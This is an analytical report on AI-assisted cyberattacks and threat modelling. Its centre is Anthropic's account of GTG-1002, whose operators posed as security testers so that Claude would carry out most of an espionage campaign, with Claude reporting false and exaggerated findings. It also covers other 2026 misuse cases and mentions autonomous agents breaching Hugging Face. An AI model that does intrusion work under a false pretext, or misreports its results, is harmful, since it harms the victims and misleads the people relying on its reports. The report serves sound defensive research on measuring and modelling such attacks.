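### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

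The operators built software that split each attack into small tasks, passed them to copies of Claude and kept track of the results. They told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to start exploiting a weakness and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work.

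Claude also reported obtaining credentials that did not work and labeled public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check all of its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The natural comparison is with SaferAI's espionage scenario.

| | SaferAI's scenario | GTG-1002, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | OC5, the most capable states | Well-resourced, state-sponsored group |
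| Targets | Defence industry, government, communications | Technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, government agencies |
| Method | Malware that keeps changing its code | Mostly open-source security-testing tools |
| AI assistance | Full access to AI of a set capability | Claude did most of the work, and people approved the main decisions |
| Failures | AI tools may hinder the attacker | False and exaggerated findings |
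| Outcome | Expected annual damage | A handful of intrusions, with no damage figure |

GTG-1002 fits this scenario poorly. Operations at RAND's OC5 level draw on expertise years ahead of public knowledge, whereas this group relied on tools that anyone can download and on an American company's monitored service. The incident looks more like a state group's routine operation, at OC4 or below, and SaferAI has no espionage scenario with such an attacker. SaferAI's list of scenarios therefore has a gap, but the incident doesn't show that the OC5 scenario is wrong.

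The campaign is also relevant to an odd result from SaferAI, whose language-model estimators expected AI to reduce the number of espionage attacks, partly because AI tools would hinder attackers. Claude's false findings show that AI tools can do this. But CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports an estimate by Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, that the campaign would have taken about ten people without AI. If he is right, AI let a small team attempt more attacks despite the errors, though one campaign can't show whether espionage increased overall.

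### Criticism of the evidence

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can search for in their own records. He also said the techniques were off-the-shelf and defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, or how often people had to intervene.

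Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others. This may well help defenders, but it does not let the public check the report. Even if the indicators were published, they would mostly confirm that the intrusions happened and would not show whether Claude or a person had issued a particular command. The evidence for the 80% to 90% figure is in Anthropic's logs, so outside researchers would need access to those logs to check it independently.

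That percentage also doesn't measure uplift. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which is too fast for a person. But ordinary scanning tools also work faster than people, so this speed doesn't show that Claude contributed 90% of the attack. Klein told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework and that people did it. Anthropic's estimate that people contributed 10% to 20% of the effort therefore presumably covers only running the campaign.

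Others doubted the claimed autonomy. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Dan Tentler, the founder of a security company, who did not believe that attackers could get AI models to do things that nobody else could. The AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, in which models completed whole attacks on simulated networks, make the claimed autonomy more plausible. But the tests used later models, so they can't confirm what Claude did in September 2025.

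Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use Claude when it could have used a private model. She suggested that the group wanted to be noticed. If so, the incident is weak evidence of how states use AI when they want to stay hidden. Klein supported the attribution by citing infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, along with office working hours and a pause on a Chinese holiday. He said he could not disclose all the evidence.

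Press reports can introduce further errors. CyberScoop's article states that the group breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic's report puts the number of targets at roughly 30. If the "handful" of successful breaches means five, about one attempt in six succeeded, whereas a researcher who took the figures from the article would record a success rate of 100%.

### A criminal who moved on to easier victims

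In early 2026, a much less skilled attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the attacker as a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write tools and run operations.

This case is unusually well documented because the attacker left plans, victims' data and the source code of custom tools on a publicly accessible server, so investigators could see failures as well as successes. The attacker got into the devices through weak passwords and exposed login pages, without exploiting any flaw in FortiGate. Attempts at anything more complicated mostly failed, and the attacker moved on from well-defended networks to easier ones.

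The OECD's *AI-Augmented Cyberattack Compromises 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Globally* (2026) classifies the case as an AI incident because press coverage stated that the attacker used AI-generated tools. This criterion tests only whether AI was used. AWS makes the stronger claim that an operation on this scale would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team.

The claim is credible for scale, since one person or a few people produced a collection of tools that would normally suggest a development team. There is little evidence that AI helped with harder targets. In the terms used by Rodriguez and colleagues, this was mainly throughput uplift. AI would probably have helped little without the weak passwords. AWS also thought the attacks on backup servers might be preparation for ransomware, but did not report that the attacker deployed any, so the case can inform only the early steps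 of a model of ransomware damage.

### Other cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of them test assumptions in existing threat models:

- A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, had AI check whether security products detected its malware, then modify and rebuild the malware until they didn't. This is much closer than GTG-1002 to the method in SaferAI's espionage scenario. It is also better corroborated, because Microsoft independently described one of the group's methods in July 2026.
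- Two undergraduates were among the operators of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group whose AI workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. RAND associates large numbers of zero-days with OC4 attackers. However, "possible" is important here, since Anthropic did not say that all of them worked.
- A single French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, targeted 42 organisations, mainly linked to European politics, and got inside at least 14. Political parties have no obvious place among SaferAI's target types.
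- One suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. SaferAI's formula needs a rule for whether this is one successful attack or 200.

Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. The cases support this as a warning to investigators, but they don't show how often students or lone activists achieve such results. Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel and describes them as atypical of misuse. It gives no numerical estimate of what these attackers would have achieved without AI.

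A person directed every step of several of the most serious compromises, so a company policy triggered only by fully automated attacks could miss severe harm. The July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had no human attacker directing it, so actor scales based on human groups did not describe it.

### Where attackers use AI

Larger samples can show which steps attackers want help with. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses MITRE ATT&CK to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop capabilities, mostly malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network.

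This fits Google DeepMind's finding that weaponization was the most common bottleneck. But a low rate of AI use for moving around a network doesn't show that AI would be unhelpful there. Attackers may already have good tools for it, or Anthropic may have banned the attackers before they reached that step.

The study also shows that a threat model can list the right steps and still miss what AI contributed. GTG-1002 used 30 ATT&CK techniques, but dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk each used about as many. The group stood out because its AI chained the techniques and decided what to do next, which ATT&CK has no entry for. An evaluator who models such an attack should record who or what decides each next step.

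### What incident records leave out

Every source of incident data shows a biased sample of attacks. Anthropic sees only how people use Claude. The FortiGate attacker used at least two AI providers, so no single provider's records would have covered the whole operation. When an attacker uses a stolen access key, the provider's records attribute the activity to the key's legitimate owner.

Attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no record with any provider. If careful attackers switch to such models, providers could ban fewer accounts even while misuse grows. Publishing only the number of bans could then give false reassurance.

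Known incidents also overrepresent careless attackers, who are easier to catch. AWS found the FortiGate attacker's plans because the attacker's server was poorly secured. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful attackers use AI, and investigators catch half of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. Careless attackers would then make up 91% of known cases but only half of all attackers.

A change in detection can be mistaken for a change in crime. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of their study, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The score also measures how concerning the activity was, so the rise can't show that more attacks succeeded.

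Incident records also miss cases that victims don't report. INTERPOL's contribution to the Paris Peace Forum white paper mentions under-reporting of sextortion, where offenders threaten to release sexual images. Companies may similarly keep quiet about a ransom to protect their reputation.

### Joining the records

The Paris Peace Forum's white paper proposes combining information from AI providers and from companies that monitor networks or individual devices. AI providers can see what attackers ask a model to do, but often can't see whether it works. The monitoring companies can see an intrusion, but usually can't tell whether the attacker used AI.

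In the GTG-1002 case, investigators could check any claims by Claude in Anthropic's logs that a stolen password worked against the victim's login records. This would give a much better estimate of how often Claude's errors hindered the attackers.

The Forum plans to publish an AI-Cyber Threat Index in November 2026. The index should be useful for following trends, but it will combine analyses from the Forum's partners instead of tracking individual incidents. Testing a particular step in a threat model requires matched cases, which a trusted third party could assemble confidentially from a sample of attacks.

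Existing channels could carry some of this information. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) describes an agreement under which the Frontier Model Forum's six member companies share threat information, and he recommends strengthening such channels before creating new ones. They would still need a way to include victims and a common rule for labelling an incident as AI-related. The white paper says no such rule exists yet.

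To estimate uplift, researchers would also need to compare the matched cases with similar attacks where they found no sign of AI use, and allow for the chance that they had missed it.

### Predictions that can fail

In its report on GTG-1002, Anthropic wrote that it had predicted AI's cyber capabilities would "continue to evolve". That prediction is probably too vague to be proved wrong. A testable threat model includes predictions of how much attack frequency, attacker skill or losses will change by a specific date, as measured by a named data source.

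Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage over the baseline. If annual figures show no rise, the modellers can review what went wrong. But AI could still have helped attackers. If it made attempts ten times as frequent while better defences cut each attempt's chance of success to a tenth of what it was, total damage would stay the same.

Predicting attempts and success rates separately would help distinguish these explanations. Modellers could also look at companies whose defences had hardly changed. If damage did not rise at those companies either, better defences would be a much weaker explanation.

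A failed prediction should therefore reduce confidence in a threat model by an amount that depends on what else happened. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks, which link uncertain factors so that new evidence about one updates the others. In a simplified example, an evaluator thinks a threat model has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, there is a 20% chance that no rise will be visible by the chosen date, and if it is wrong, a 90% chance. Seeing no rise lowers the evaluator's confidence to 18%. If improved defences meant a 60% chance of no visible rise even when the threat model was right, confidence would fall only to 40%.

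The choice of data also matters. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts to predict the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median forecasts, in billions of dollars, were:

| AI progress by 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25 | 35 | 46 |
| Rapid | 31 | 50 | 70 |

These forecasts have dates and a named data source, which is an improvement on vague warnings. But nobody can be sure which row applies until 2030, and total losses are a poor test of a model of network intrusion. IC3 figures for 2025 include $8.6 billion from investment fraud and only $435 million from data breaches. A tenfold rise in data-breach losses would add about 19% to the total, and could easily go unnoticed because the total has recently grown by about 27% a year.

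A better prediction for SaferAI's scenario of ransomware against small companies might be that attempts will double between 2025 and 2027, and that the share that succeed will rise by a quarter, according to a named security company's records. A separate prediction about skill could give the expected share of attackers with no previous experience of ransomware. The results for attempts and success could then be read as follows:

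| Result | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Attempts and success rate both rise | The threat model is right, although other changes may have contributed |
| Attempts rise but success rate falls | Defences improved, or AI attracted less capable attackers |
| Attempts stay flat although attackers use AI heavily | AI replaced other tools or staff without adding attacks |
| Attempts stay flat and attackers rarely use AI | Attackers could not get access or saw little benefit |

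### When to question a new panel

Organisers should decide in advance which events would make them reopen a threat model. Otherwise they may react to every alarming headline, or keep finding reasons to leave an old estimate alone. Reasonable triggers include:

- An attacker well below the assumed level completes the attack.
- Attackers skip a step that the model treats as essential, or automate one that experts thought needed a person.
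- Attack frequency, success or losses fall outside the panel's range on the date it specified.
- A developer publishes the weights of a model as capable as the one the panel was asked to imagine.
- Defenders widely adopt a measure that blocks one of the steps, or attackers find a reliable way round an existing defence.

GTG-1002 would have met the condition about automation for any threat model in which a person carried out each step. The FortiGate campaign probably would not have met any of the conditions for a model of opportunistic criminals who exploit weak passwords. Organisers could still use the campaign to update their estimate of how many victims one attacker can reach, without calling the experts back.

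A new panel needs to reconsider only the affected parts of the model, along with an unchanged reference question. If a single disputed report triggered the review, organisers can first look for confirmation from victims or another investigator. They should set a deadline for this, because the evidence may be confidential and never appear.
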